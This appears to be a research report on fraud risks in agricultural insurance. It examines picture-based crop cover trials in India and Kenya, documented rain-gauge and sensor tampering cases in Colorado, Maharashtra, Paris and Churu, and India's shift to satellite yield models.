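| Fertiliser (kg per acre) | 112 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 |
| Herbicide (g per acre) | 312 | −34 | −84 to +17 |
| Labour (days per acre) | 19.9 | −0.4 | −2.5 to +1.7 |
| Damage assessed from pictures (%) | 7.6 | +0.9 | −3.2 to +5.0 |
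| Yield (quintals per acre) | 19.8 | −0.3 | −1.5 to +0.8 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Farmers with picture cover applied one fertiliser slightly less often but did not use less of it overall. Ceballos and Kramer find no evidence of moral hazard and note that their comparison would also have picked up fraud.

### How much cheating the Indian trial could have missed

The fertiliser result is precise enough to make a cut of more than 2% unlikely, although farmers reported the amounts themselves and those with picture cover might have overstated them. The damage result is much less precise. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in assessed damage only if the true rise was at least about 5.8 percentage points, on an average of 7.6, although Ceballos and colleagues write that the trial was large enough to detect effects that would threaten the product. The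 range in the table is wide enough that one in eight farmers with picture cover could have made a healthy field look 40% damaged.

Farmers' misunderstanding of their cover weakened the test further. In the villages with only weather cover, 56.5% of farmers believed that their insurance also paid for damage visible in the pictures, compared with 92% in the villages with picture cover. If this belief is what tempts farmers to cheat, the trial compared two groups that differed in it by only 36 percentage points. Scaling up the damage estimate to allow for this raises the top of the range from 5 points to about 14. The researchers made a similar correction and still found no significant effect on damage or yields, but the correction can't recover the lost precision.

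Farmers also followed a looser protocol than the one described above. To prevent tampering, the app accepted pictures only near the enrolled location, but phones often recorded the wrong position, so the app blocked honest farmers. It also crashed often, and only farmers who received a new phone from the project could install it. Of the 592 farmers who agreed to take part, about 470 sent any pictures. The researchers dropped a rule about the time of day and reduced the requirement to two pictures after the new year, which 376 farmers met. They had accidentally given out more phones in the villages without picture cover, so 55% of farmers there met the requirement, compared with 48% in the others.

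A farmer who takes only two pictures has far more freedom to choose the moment than one who takes two or three a week. Gaming still did not show up, which is mildly reassuring, but this may only mean that few people tried. Cover was free, and a field team helped farmers throughout the season. Nobody had yet seen the scheme pay out, because the first payments arrived in August 2017, months after the harvest. Ceballos and Kramer say that moral hazard and adverse selection may appear as farmers get to know the product.

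The harvest samples give some idea of how easily a false claim could pass. The pictures showed enough damage to trigger a payment in 37 cases, including those of farmers who had no picture cover. The worst of these fields were clearly real losses. The samples averaged 10 quintals per acre where the experts saw damage of 50% or more, and 20 where they saw little or none. Ceballos, Kramer and Robles (2019), in *The feasibility of Picture-Based Insurance (PBI)*, found that severe damage was visible at 71% of the affected sites, while index products identified at most 34%.

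In a simulation with 357 of the farmers, the pictures triggered payments for 75% of those who had lost at least half their crop, but for only 7.3% of those who had lost between 20% and 50% and 7.1% of those who had lost less than 20%. Because most farmers were in the last group, about 22 of the roughly 35 payments would have gone to people whose samples showed little or no loss. Honest error could explain all of these payments, since each sample covered only two square metres and experts can misjudge a picture. But if so many mismatches can arise honestly, an insurer that compared pictures with harvests would struggle to identify staged pictures.

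The teams also cut their samples on either side of the pole, in the part of the field shown in the photographs. If a farmer had ruined only that part, the samples would have shown the same damage as the photographs. A sample from a random spot elsewhere in the plot would be a better check.

### Who would buy picture cover

Adverse selection could hardly arise in the trial itself, because the researchers picked the farmers at random and gave them the insurance for free. Ceballos and Kramer tested for it afterwards with 100 farmers. Each farmer wrote down the most they would pay for each of several products, then scratched a card that revealed a random product and price. Farmers who had bid at least that price for the product had to buy it at that price, so they gained nothing by bidding more or less than the cover was worth to them.

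Farmers bid an average of 6.7% of the sum insured for picture-based cover and 5.7% for weather-based cover. Those with lower yields or more visible damage did not bid significantly more. Farmers also chose which plot to insure, and tended to pick larger plots close to home. The chosen plots had almost the same past yields as the others and were no further from irrigation.

The result on plots is more convincing than the result on bids, because it compares plots belonging to the same farmer. The bids came from fewer than 100 people, whom the researchers had picked because they sent in the most photographs, so farmers who planned to exploit the scheme might not be among them. The insurer had priced weather and picture cover together at 29% of the sum insured, which was more than any farmer in the group would have paid.

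In a larger trial in Haryana, completed in February 2025, only about 22% of eligible farmers agreed to send pictures, even in return for free insurance or cash, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes. Payments were few and came late. The trial found little or no effect on the inputs farmers used, which fits the earlier result, but farmers had little reason to game a scheme that rarely paid.

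### The Kenyan trial

In *See It Grow*, Kramer, Cecchi and colleagues (2025) tested picture-based insurance for longer and on a larger scale. They worked in 191 villages in seven Kenyan counties from 2019 to 2022, with farmers who grew maize, sorghum or green gram. They assigned 40% of the villages to picture cover, 20% to weather cover and 40% to a control group. Farmers in the first two groups had free insurance for three seasons. In the fourth, they had to buy it, with a subsidy of 20% or 80% set at random for each farmer. Farmers in the control group could buy weather cover without a subsidy.

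| | Control | Weather cover | Picture cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought insurance, 20% subsidy | – | 18% | 29% |
| Bought insurance, 80% subsidy | – | 21% | 35% |
| Bought insurance, no subsidy | 13% | – | – |
| Used fertiliser, all farmers | 67% | 76% | 77% |
| Used fertiliser, insured farmers only | 67% | 90% | 73% |

Picture cover was clearly more popular than weather cover, and farmers who were offered it were more likely to trust the insurer and expect to be paid after a loss. The last row is more worrying for an insurer, because buyers of picture cover were 17 percentage points less likely to use fertiliser than buyers of weather cover. This could be moral hazard, or picture cover may have attracted people who would have used less fertiliser anyway.

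Kramer and colleagues favour the second explanation. They used a statistical model that corrects for differences between people who buy insurance and people who don't. After the correction, weather cover raised fertiliser use among the insured by 31 percentage points and picture cover raised it by 23, a gap that was no longer significant (p = 0.46). The two effects could still differ. The model uses the random subsidy to separate the decision to buy from the decision to fertilise, and the larger subsidy raised purchases by only 3 to 6 points. With so small an increase, the trial could easily miss a moderate amount of moral hazard.

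If the second explanation is right, adverse selection may be a problem. Picture cover gained the most buyers among women and in dry counties, where the weather is most volatile. Kramer and colleagues see this as a success, because insurance reached people who needed it. An insurer would also want to know whether those people claim more than others. It could charge more in dry counties, but not for risks it can't observe within a county. The trial measured purchases and fertiliser, so it doesn't show how large that problem is.

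### When a neighbour takes the pictures

Fewer than a third of the Kenyan farmers owned a smartphone at the start, so the project recruited a "champion farmer" in each village and gave them a phone to photograph the plots of about 20 neighbours. The neighbours could no longer choose the timing or angle of a picture, or alter it before sending it. They could influence the photographs only by damaging the crop or persuading the champion to help.

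Champions may not be hard to win over. They also sold the insurance, along with seeds, and policies are easier to sell in a village where last year's policies paid. They live among the farmers whose plots they photograph, and most farmers said they had a good relationship with their champion. The arrangement looks more like Gujarat's old audit system than its reformed one. A dishonest champion could also falsify photographs of 20 plots and share the proceeds, whereas a farmer who cheats with a phone gains only one payment.

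However, an insurer can check 191 champions much more easily than thousands of farmers. It could send a champion from another village to photograph a few randomly chosen plots again and, as in Gujarat, pay champions more when their results match those of the repeat visits. It could also have someone other than the champions sell the policies.

The trial did not test any of this. Champions took the pictures in all three groups, so the researchers could not compare them with pictures taken by farmers or outsiders. They also did not check the photographs against independently measured harvests. Kenya had one of its worst droughts in 40 years during the project, so many farmers in the dry counties would have had real damage to show and no need to fake it.

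### Crop photographs in India's national scheme

India has since begun to use crop photographs on a much larger scale. Its national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), pays mainly on average yields in an area but also covers individual losses from local disasters such as hail and floods. In 2025 the agriculture ministry introduced an app called CROPIC, short for Collection of Real-Time Observations and Photos of Crops. Takshashila Institution's *CROPIC* (2025) describes a first phase in 50 districts, covering the 2025 monsoon season and the following winter, with image-recognition software to judge crop health and estimate losses. In early 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau listed CROPIC among the AI tools it said were making the scheme faster and more transparent.

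According to Agri Times' *CROPIC app brings real-time crop loss assessment under PMFBY* (2025), the photographs are used to confirm that farmers grow the crop they have insured and to assess losses from local disasters. Confirming the crop is harder to game than assessing losses. Farmers who insure a crop they never planted would have to fake a whole season of photographs, while honest farmers only have to photograph what is there. In a loss assessment, the crop is real and only the extent of the damage is in dispute.

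Much then depends on who takes the photographs. Agri Times says that both farmers and field coordinators do. A summary for civil-service exam candidates, Vajiram & Ravi's *CROPIC Initiative*, says that farmers supply pictures during the season but officials take them when a payment is due. If the scheme works that way in practice, the division is sensible, because the farmer's pictures show how the crop looked before the loss and someone who doesn't receive the payment records the loss itself. Officials can still come under local pressure, but a false photograph of one hail-damaged field affects only one claim, unlike a false yield figure for a whole village.

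In Kenya, insurers have started to replace the experts who assess farmers' photographs with image models trained on photographs those experts have already labelled. If some of those photographs showed staged damage that the experts had taken for real, the model would learn to pay for it, and tests against the same labels would not reveal the error. Insurers could get labels that don't depend on the photographs by sampling the harvest in randomly chosen fields.

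### Edited and generated pictures

Neither trial tested whether the protocol can stop edited or generated images. When the Indian trial ended in 2017, convincingly faking a photograph of a familiar field took skill and time. Image models can now change the crop in a photograph within seconds without altering the trees behind it.

Several of the safeguards offer little protection against altered pictures. The pole, the overlay and the location record help show that the camera was in the right place, but an altered picture can start from a real photograph taken there. Ceballos and colleagues planned to add checks on the phone's compass and tilt, and on fixed objects in the background, but these have the same limitation. Three experts may well agree about the same false picture, so their agreement is not evidence that it is genuine.

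A series of pictures taken through the season is harder to fake than one or two. Once a farmer has uploaded a photograph, the insurer has a copy that the farmer can't change. A farmer who decides in February to fake a loss has to produce pictures that fit everything sent since November, then alter each new one until harvest. The false damage also has to fit the weather. If the pictures show wheat flattened by hail, the neighbours' fields should show some damage too. A scheme that asks for a single photograph after a loss, or lets farmers send only two, has none of these checks.

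Software that checks photographs for signs of editing can help insurers choose which claims to examine, but they shouldn't use it to decide claims. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 claims contain altered photographs, and that the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims. It would flag 18 false claims and 49 honest ones, so an insurer that refused every flagged claim would reject more than two honest claims for each false one.

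Another approach is for the phone to sign each picture digitally when it is taken. The phone computes the signature from the image with a secret key stored in its hardware, and any later change to the image makes the signature invalid. An open standard called C2PA sets out a format for such records. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since a particular device produced it, but not that the scene was real, because a phone will also sign a photograph of a screen or of a deliberately damaged strip of wheat. Signing also requires suitable phones. In the Indian trial, even an ordinary app was hard to run on older ones, so requiring signatures could exclude the poorest farmers, much as the location check turned away honest ones.

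If the insurer can impose real penalties, deterring farmers from editing photographs takes only a somewhat higher chance of detection than deterring them from damaging crops. With a penalty of three times the payment, a 19% chance of detection is enough to make it unprofitable for the farmer to ruin a strip worth ₹3,200 to collect ₹13,000. If editing a picture costs nothing, the chance has to be 25%. But if the only punishment is losing the payment, the chance of detection has to be 75% to deter the farmer from ruining the strip, and editing a picture is worth trying unless detection is certain. Many small farmers could not pay a fine of ₹39,000, so insurers may need other penalties, such as a ban from subsidised cover.

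Visiting a random share of claimants would help detect both staged and edited pictures. In the Indian trial, about one farmer in ten had enough visible damage to claim. Checking a quarter of those claims at $10.71 each would add only about $0.27 per insured farmer to the $5.35 spent on assessing pictures. But the visits have to take place while the crop is still standing. The experts in the trial did not start looking at the pictures until April, around harvest time, so an insurer that wanted to make visits would have to assess the photographs as they came in.

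## Reported cases of tampering with weather instruments

Rain gauges stand unattended in the open, so tampering can be harder to trace than a false crop photograph from a farmer the insurer knows. One false reading can also change the payment on every policy tied to the gauge. The evidence of tampering varies in strength and comes from prosecutions, official complaints and press reports. Two ranchers in Colorado pleaded guilty in a scheme to block rain gauges. Officials in Maharashtra and Paris suspect tampering, but no court has yet established who did it. Farmers in Churu, a district of Rajasthan, accused the insurer's side of using false data.

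### Colorado and Kansas: rain gauges behind a federal index

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) subsidises insurance that pays ranchers when too little rain falls. One plan, Annual Forage, covers crops planted each year to feed livestock, and a much larger plan covers permanent pasture. Under both, the rancher picks a two-month period and is paid if rain in the area falls below a chosen share of its long-term average, such as 80%. Payment depends on rainfall alone, so the rancher collects even if the grass grows well, as The Colorado Sun explains.

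The insured sums also exceeded what the land could produce, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations* (2019). The plan based them on state averages that mixed irrigated and unirrigated hay, and ranchers could raise them by up to half. An inch of rain missing from the gauge could therefore bring a rancher more in insurance payments than an inch of rain would have added to the crop's value.

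The rain gauges stood at airstrips, at town halls and along empty back roads, where anyone could reach them. In this type of gauge, rain usually runs through a funnel into a tiny bucket, which tips when full and closes an electrical circuit, recording a hundredth of an inch. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Colorado reports in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* that Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, who ranched near Springfield, Colorado, covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires and detached the buckets. Jagers's son used a cake pan as a cover, and a farmhand, Mark Fox, covered gauges just before storms.

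AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* reports at least 16 damaged stations, while the federal auditors counted 11 tampered gauges in the states they reviewed. The damage to the equipment came to about $11,000, far less than the millions of dollars paid out because of the false readings.

### Why averaging several gauges did not prevent the fraud

The index was supposed to be hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on a single gauge. It divides the country into squares about 17 miles across. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which includes the weather service, estimates the rainfall in each square by combining readings from several gauges in the area, a method called interpolation. The Colorado Sun reports that each square has at least four reliable stations. True readings from the other gauges therefore reduce the effect of one false zero.

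In a simplified example, four gauges count equally and each receives its normal 3 inches of rain. Payment begins when the index falls to 80% of normal and rises steadily to the maximum when the index shows no rain.

| Gauges blocked | Estimated rain | Share of normal | Share of maximum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 in | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.25 in | 75% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.50 in | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.75 in | 25% | 69% |
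| 4 | 0 in | 0% | 100% |

Blocking one gauge adds little to the payment, but blocking a second adds five times as much. Averaging the readings therefore deters someone who can reach only one gauge but rewards anyone willing to drive to several. Esch and Jagers had helpers, vehicles and silicone, so they could easily block extra stations. In a dry season, even one gauge is worth blocking. If all four had recorded 80% of normal, just short of a payment, blocking one would have lowered the estimate to 60% and released a quarter of the maximum.

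Because interpolation can use one gauge in the estimates for several squares, a false zero can also raise payments to ranchers who live miles from the gauge. In a second state, the auditors found a gauge that had recorded no rain for eight months while gauges nearby recorded some. Its readings affected payments there, whether the cause was tampering or a fault.

### Warnings that came before the payments

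During the winter of 2016–17, forecasters in Pueblo, Colorado, watched storms pass over stations that recorded nothing. On New Year's Day, a crew found cut wires at Syracuse, Kansas. By the end of April there had been more than a dozen further repair tickets, for silicone plugs, baking pans and loosened bolts. Jennifer Stark, who ran the Pueblo office, had never seen a case of tampering and at first suspected faulty equipment. After a storm in March, Jagers's son went back for his cake pan, found it gone and assumed someone had noticed it.

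In December 2016, a private company told USDA's Risk Management Agency that gauges showed signs of tampering. Federal investigators also saw unusual insurance payouts in the area, and they contacted the weather service in early 2017.

Esch still received about $2.95 million between 23 and 28 June 2017, according to bank deposits listed by AgWeb. This was six months after the company's warning and two months after the series of repairs. The agency had no procedure for spotting odd readings before it paid. Its officials told the auditors that they realised what had happened only after producers had received their payments for 2016 and 2017. People outside the agency had reported every instance of tampering that the auditors reviewed.

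Comparing gauges with radar and with each other exposed the fraud. The comparisons failed as a safeguard because the forecasters and technicians who made them had no say over the payments.

### What the ranchers took and what they paid

The false claims in the Colorado fraud were worth about half the $6.5 million or $6.6 million that press accounts often describe as stolen. The press figure is the total of two sums that the ranchers agreed or were ordered to pay.

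| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $3.13 million | False claims by Esch, Jagers and Jagers's son, according to prosecutors |
| $3.1 million | Restitution by Esch and Jagers in the criminal case |
| $3.5 million | Their settlement of the civil case |
| $3.54 million | Overpayments to three producers for the 2017 crop year, according to auditors |
| At least $8.52 million | Overpayments to all producers in one state for that year, according to auditors |

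The auditors did not name the state or the producers, but AgWeb identifies the state as Colorado and the producers as a small group in Baca County, where Springfield is. About $5 million of the state's overpayments therefore went to other policyholders. Some of them had ties to the two ranchers, because according to the civil settlement the scheme affected payments to "individuals and entities affiliated with" each rancher. Others may have gained without knowing it, and investigators had to take care not to accuse them. The $8.52 million equals about a fifth of what the Annual Forage plan paid that year across all eight of its states.

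Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty. Esch went to prison for two months and Jagers for six. Jagers's son made a separate plea agreement and served no time. Restitution only returned the money from the false claims, so the financial penalty was the $3.5 million settlement, or about 1.1 times the gain. A penalty of that size makes tampering unprofitable only if the chance of detection is at least 47%. Prison and disgrace probably deter many people more than the financial penalty does. But the punishment was slow. The case did not end until early 2024, more than six years after the June payments.

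The farmhand's role shows how hard such a fraud is to keep secret. Fox demanded money from Esch for staying silent, once asking for $21 million, and Esch paid tens of thousands of dollars. Fox then sued as a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Fox died in 2023 after escaping from jail, and the estate was due about $500,000. Such rewards give insiders a reason to report frauds that benefit their neighbours. In this case, though, investigators had contacted the weather service nearly four years before Fox sued.

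### What USDA changed

After the fraud, the Risk Management Agency and NOAA set up a list of suspicious gauges. NOAA excludes a listed gauge from the data until someone has investigated and cleared it. If this procedure had existed in the spring of 2017, the repair tickets alone would have justified excluding several gauges before the June payments. The auditors recorded the new procedure but did not test how well it worked. By the 2018 crop year, ranchers in Colorado and New Mexico could also no longer raise their insured sums above the standard value, which reduced how much they could gain by blocking a gauge.

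It is important that the check comes before payment because, under the policy terms, an index value that the agency has published is "conclusively presumed to be accurate", and the agency will not change it. The auditors recommended recovering the $8.52 million, but the agency refused because it expected to lose in court, and the auditors accepted this. The rule protects honest ranchers from having to return money years later, but it also protects payments based on false readings that nobody catches before publication.

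In 2026 the USDA Risk Management Agency began moving its rainfall insurance plans to a different NOAA dataset. ProAg's *USDA Announces Rainfall Data Upgrade for Key Crop Insurance Programs* (2026) gives the dates as 31 August 2026 for pasture cover and 30 April 2027 for Annual Forage. The agency's stated reasons are easier access, faster payments and the possibility of adding stations, and it does not cite fraud.

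More stations would dilute each false reading, and data that open in an ordinary spreadsheet would help outsiders, who raised the alarm last time, spot tampering. But faster payments could leave less time to catch a blocked gauge before the index becomes final. The stakes have also grown, with land enrolled in the rainfall plans rising from 98 million acres in 2018 to 291 million in 2023, according to The Colorado Sun.

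### Maharashtra: rain without rainy weather

Fruit and vegetable growers in Maharashtra can buy insurance under the Indian weather-index scheme that Clarke and colleagues studied. Some policies pay out for too much rain and others for cold. A private company, Skymet, maintains the state's automatic weather stations, which are spread across the countryside.

From 28 August to 2 September 2020, the rain sensor at Deodaithan in Ahmednagar district recorded medium to heavy rain, but the station's other readings did not fit rainy weather. Agriculture officials concluded that someone had tampered with the gauge to reach the trigger for excess rain, Deccan Herald reported. The year before, three reports of tampering had come from Jalgaon, another district, where people had placed blocks of ice on radiation sensors to produce low temperature readings. Clarke and colleagues had already mentioned reports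 of a very similar method in 2012.

Faking rain may be harder to trace than hiding it, because water poured into a gauge drains away, while a cake pan or a plug of silicone stays on the gauge until someone removes it. But real rain usually comes with humid air and weak sunlight, so anyone faking it convincingly would have to falsify several sensors' readings at once. Comparing sensors at the same station also handles local showers better than comparing stations does, because a shower can miss the next gauge but will still make the air humid where it falls. The method would work less well on a damp monsoon day, when extra water in the gauge would match the station's other readings.

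Police opened a case against the people accused of the Deodaithan tampering, but a police report does not prove the accusation. Deccan Herald does not report how much money a false trigger would have released.

The state's agriculture department planned to install nearly 2,092 cameras at weather stations. Cameras can show who approached an instrument, which no comparison of readings or claims can do. They would not help if somebody changed the data after it left the station.

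Together, the cameras would produce about 50,000 hours of video a day, and officials said a company had offered to monitor the stations with AI. Storing the video and reviewing only the hours when a station's readings contradict each other would take less work. Deccan Herald reported only a plan, which is evidence that officials took the problem seriously but not that the cameras were installed or reduced tampering.

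### Paris: a warm evening at one airport sensor

The Paris case concerns bets, but payouts depended on a measurement, as in index insurance. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, offered daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them on readings from one station that Météo-France, the national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The sensor reportedly stood near the edge of the airport.

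Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) describes two sudden jumps in recorded temperature, of 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on the evening of 15 April. On 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

Traders and weather enthusiasts spotted the jumps, as did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather insurance for clients at the airport. The drop in humidity fits the popular but unconfirmed theory that someone held a hair dryer or lighter to the instrument, because warming air by five degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. A gust of warm, dry air would do the same, so the comparison with other stations is stronger evidence of tampering. Michigan Public reported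 in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

The two contracts attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual volume. One anonymous trader staked $119 on the second evening and made a profit of $21,398, about 180 times the stake, so other traders had evidently treated the result as settled. Mealha reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* that a user made almost €30,000 on 6 April, but dates the second spike to 19 April, which does not match the station data.

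A farmer has to buy insurance before knowing how much rain will fall, and so may gain nothing by tampering with a gauge. A bettor, however, can wait until the day's true maximum temperature is almost certain, buy the unlikely outcome for very little, and then try to make the instrument record it. The bettor's contract also pays all or nothing, so a change of one degree can decide the whole payment. A gradual payment schedule would avoid this.

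Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with an automated data system. The agency told DL News that it had relied on physical findings from one instrument as well as on the data. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). By early December no arrest or charge had become public.

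In July, ANJ, the French gambling regulator, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promoted illegal gambling. The regulator also mentioned the weather bets and the lack of identity checks on users. Dawson (2026), in *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action*, reports that the company has challenged the order in court. Prosecution is a weaker threat without identity checks. The trader who made $21,398 deleted the account, whereas an insurer knows its policyholders' names.

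From 19 April, Polymarket settled Paris bets on readings from a different airport, Le Bourget, but it neither cancelled the earlier contracts nor refunded the losers. Replacing a suspect station is a quick way to restore a trustworthy record, as long as nobody interferes with the new one. It does not reduce the incentive to tamper, because all the money still depends on one sensor.

Basing payments on the median reading from three nearby stations would be a stronger remedy, since a person would have to heat two of them to move the median far. This would work well for temperature, which usually changes little over a few kilometres. It would work less well for rainfall, because the median would also discard a real cloudburst that hit only one gauge.

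People suspected tampering much sooner in Paris than in Colorado, where, according to Fox, it began years before anyone reacted. This may be partly because of who lost money. Every winning bet on Polymarket has a loser on the other side, often someone who follows the readings minute by minute and has reason to complain. In Colorado the neighbours gained, while insurers and a distant government programme bore the losses.

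### Churu: when the payer gains from the error

Insurers can also gain from false readings, because they save money when a reading fails to reach the trigger for payment. After a poor harvest in 2012, farmers in Churu claimed on weather policies from ICICI Lombard, which was behind the 2004 rainfall contract described earlier. The insurer refused to pay. Its data came from a private company, National Collateral Management Services, and showed normal temperature and humidity.

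The data company owned the stations and supplied the official record, so the farmers could not have changed either. But the stations stored 24 hours of readings where farmers could see them, and the farmers had been copying the figures down. Their copies did not match the insurer's data. The state government consulted the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, a public research body, whose own data agreed with the farmers'. ICICI Lombard then paid ₹2.5 billion, according to Down To Earth.

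This is strong evidence that the insurer's figures were wrong, but not that anyone falsified them. No one investigated how the error arose or who was responsible, and the accusation of fraud comes from the head of a farmers' organisation in the district. The error may have an innocent explanation, since a Rajasthan official told the magazine that when a station fails, the government uses readings from the stations around it. Those readings could differ from what farmers saw locally.

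Still, the arrangement gave farmers little reason to trust it. Scheme officials said that state or district authorities choose the data companies, but after the dispute ICICI Lombard promised to replace its provider. If the insurer can drop a company whose readings trigger large payments, that company is in much the same position as the Gujarat auditors who were hired and paid by the factories.

Replacing the provider with Skymet may have made matters worse for the farmers, because Skymet's stations displayed only the current reading. A farmer who wanted to check a claim would have had to stand there all day writing down the figures. The change removed the provider under suspicion, but also the cross-check that had exposed the discrepancy. Publishing every reading as the station records it would cost little and would let each side check the other. A rule that lets only the insurer question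 a reading protects against tampering by farmers but does not correct errors in the insurer's favour.

### Why discovered cases cannot give a rate

All four cases came to light because radar, another sensor, a neighbouring station or a farmer's notebook contradicted the instrument's readings. Tampering that no other record contradicted would not be among them. One account traces the Colorado scheme to local talk about a bird that had got into a gauge and lowered its readings. A few twigs in a funnel would look like an accident, and a gauge that read 15% low would look like patchy rain. Esch and Jagers used methods that were far easier to notice, but the payments still went through.

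Nobody knows for certain how long even their scheme lasted. The criminal case covers July 2016 to June 2017. NOAA officials told the auditors that tampering began in the middle or later part of 2015. Fox said it went back to at least 2010 and continued after 2017. Fox was an extortionist who stood to gain financially from a larger fraud, but prosecutors did look into other years and were constrained by the statute of limitations.

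The lack of further cases is only weakly reassuring. Stark knew of no other tampering in 31 years at the weather service, but rainfall began to determine these insurance payments only in 2007. The Risk Management Agency said that a review of 2022 payments found no errors related to fraud. But a review that compares payments with the published index could not detect a blocked gauge, because payments based on that gauge would match the index.

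Estimating the rate of tampering would require checking every gauge, including those nobody suspects. NOAA's rainfall records go back to the 1940s, long before anyone could profit from a dry reading. Gauges surrounded by heavily insured land could be compared with radar or with gauges where little money was at stake. If they began to read low after 2007, mainly in the insured months, the gap would give a first estimate of how much rain went unrecorded.

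## Replacing local yield measurement with satellite models in Madhya Pradesh

India's national crop insurance scheme, PMFBY, bases payments mainly on the size of the harvest, so they depend on the people who cut and weigh sample crops. In 2023 Madhya Pradesh replaced their figures for its main crops with yields that models estimate from satellite images, weather records and field reports. Payments in some districts are now far lower than before. Many large soybean farmers blame the satellites, while insurers say false harvest records inflated the earlier payments.

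### How a harvest becomes a payment

The scheme treats all the fields of one crop in a small area, usually one village council's territory, as a single unit. Under the traditional method, the payment depends on crop-cutting experiments in fields that officials choose at random. Officials carry out more than a million of these experiments a year across India, generally 8 to 24 per crop in each unit, as Mahaur and Khurana (2026) report in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, a study for the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in New Delhi.

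The average of the samples is the season's measured yield, AY. The threshold yield, TY, is the average of the best five of the last seven years, multiplied by a percentage that the state sets. When AY is below TY, every insured farmer who grows that crop in the unit receives

claim per hectare = (TY − AY) / TY × sum insured per hectare

With so few samples, one or two can decide the payment. Suppose the threshold is 900 kg per hectare, the sum insured is ₹42,000 per hectare, and officials cut eight plots. If all eight yield 1,000 kg per hectare, farmers receive nothing. If someone falsely records two of them as 400 kg, the average drops to 850 kg and farmers receive ₹2,333 per insured hectare. If two of the eight chosen fields really did yield 400 kg, farmers would be due the same amount, but someone could deny them the payment by swapping those fields for healthy ones.

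### Farmers and insurers want opposite readings

Small soybean farmers told Mahaur and Khurana that large farmers used to get generous claims through their ties with politicians and with patwaris, the local officials who keep land records. District officials and insurers said that people often reported yields below the true ones, and that some claims went to places with no loss. Large farmers would have had the most reason to seek a false yield figure, because the scheme pays by the hectare. A false figure that brings ₹2,333 to a farmer with one hectare brings about ₹47,000 to a neighbour with 20.

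Some small farmers said they got nothing while the patwari's relatives received payouts. A false crop-cutting figure can't explain this if both groups insured soybean in the same unit, because they would receive the same rate. The favoured farmers may have lived in other units, or collected the separate payments for hail and floods, which assessors decide farm by farm. The interviews are therefore stronger evidence that local influence affected payouts than that it always did so through the weighing of crops.

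Insurers gain when yields are overstated, because they pay out less. In a column for Deccan Herald, a farmer from Uttara Kannada, Karnataka, describes losing two acres of rice to a cyclone and wild boar. Officials had already picked the plot at random for crop-cutting. When the farmer reported the damage, an official replied that they had sampled another field with a good crop, and admitted that the insurer's staff had insisted on higher-yielding plots. This is one person's account of one conversation.

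The scheme lets insurers send witnesses to crop-cutting, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), a government factsheet. A witness can stop an official who favours farmers from recording a low weight, but is also well placed to argue for measuring a better field. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Implementation of PMFBY in Odisha* (2025), an answer to parliament, lists disputes between states and insurers over yield data among the main causes of complaints about claims.

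Farmers sometimes want a high yield figure instead of a low one. District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that some farmers exaggerate their yields to another state scheme, which compensates them when market prices fall below the official support price. A state could compare the two schemes' records to catch farmers who claim a poor harvest in one and a large harvest in the other.

### The change of measurement

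The central government introduced its Yield Estimation System based on Technology, or YES-TECH, in July 2023. States that adopt it combine a model's yield estimate with the crop-cutting result, and must give the model at least 30% of the weight. Mahaur and Khurana list five states at 30%, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, and three at 40% (Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh). According to the government factsheet, some states have now reached 50%. Madhya Pradesh, which had tested a similar system in 2022, went straight to 100%, and is the only major farming state to have done so.

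The table shows the effect of that choice, assuming a threshold of 900 kg, a crop-cutting result of 600 kg and a model estimate of 1,000 kg.

| Weight on the model | Yield used (kg per hectare) | Payment (₹ per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 14,000 |
| 30% | 720 | 8,400 |
| 40% | 760 | 6,533 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

If the fields yielded 1,000 kg, no payment is due, and a higher weight on the model saves money. If they yielded 600 kg and the model missed the loss, farmers are due ₹14,000, and a higher weight reduces what they receive. A partial weight limits the damage from either error, but someone who controls the crop-cutting figure can offset it by exaggerating the loss further. With 30% weight on the model, recording 429 kg instead of 600 brings the payment back to ₹14,000.

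Madhya Pradesh uses a different type of model in each season. For soybean and rice, which grow during the monsoon, a machine-learning model relates past yields to satellite measurements, weather and soil. For winter wheat, a "semi-physical" model estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbs and how much plant matter it produces from that light. The wheat model requires no past yield records. A state science council runs the models, and the National Remote Sensing Centre in Hyderabad reviews the results.

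### How past under-reporting lowers the benchmark

The new measurements did not replace the old ones entirely, because the threshold still depends on seven years of records. Mahaur and Khurana illustrate the problem with two villages that both harvest 750 kg of soybean per hectare in 2025, with ₹42,000 insured. In the first, the best five yields on record average 1,110 kg and the state's percentage is 90%, which makes the threshold 999 kg. In the second, earlier records are lower. The best five average 847 kg and the threshold is about 762 kg. The payments per hectare are

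first village: (999 − 750) / 999 × 42,000 = ₹10,468

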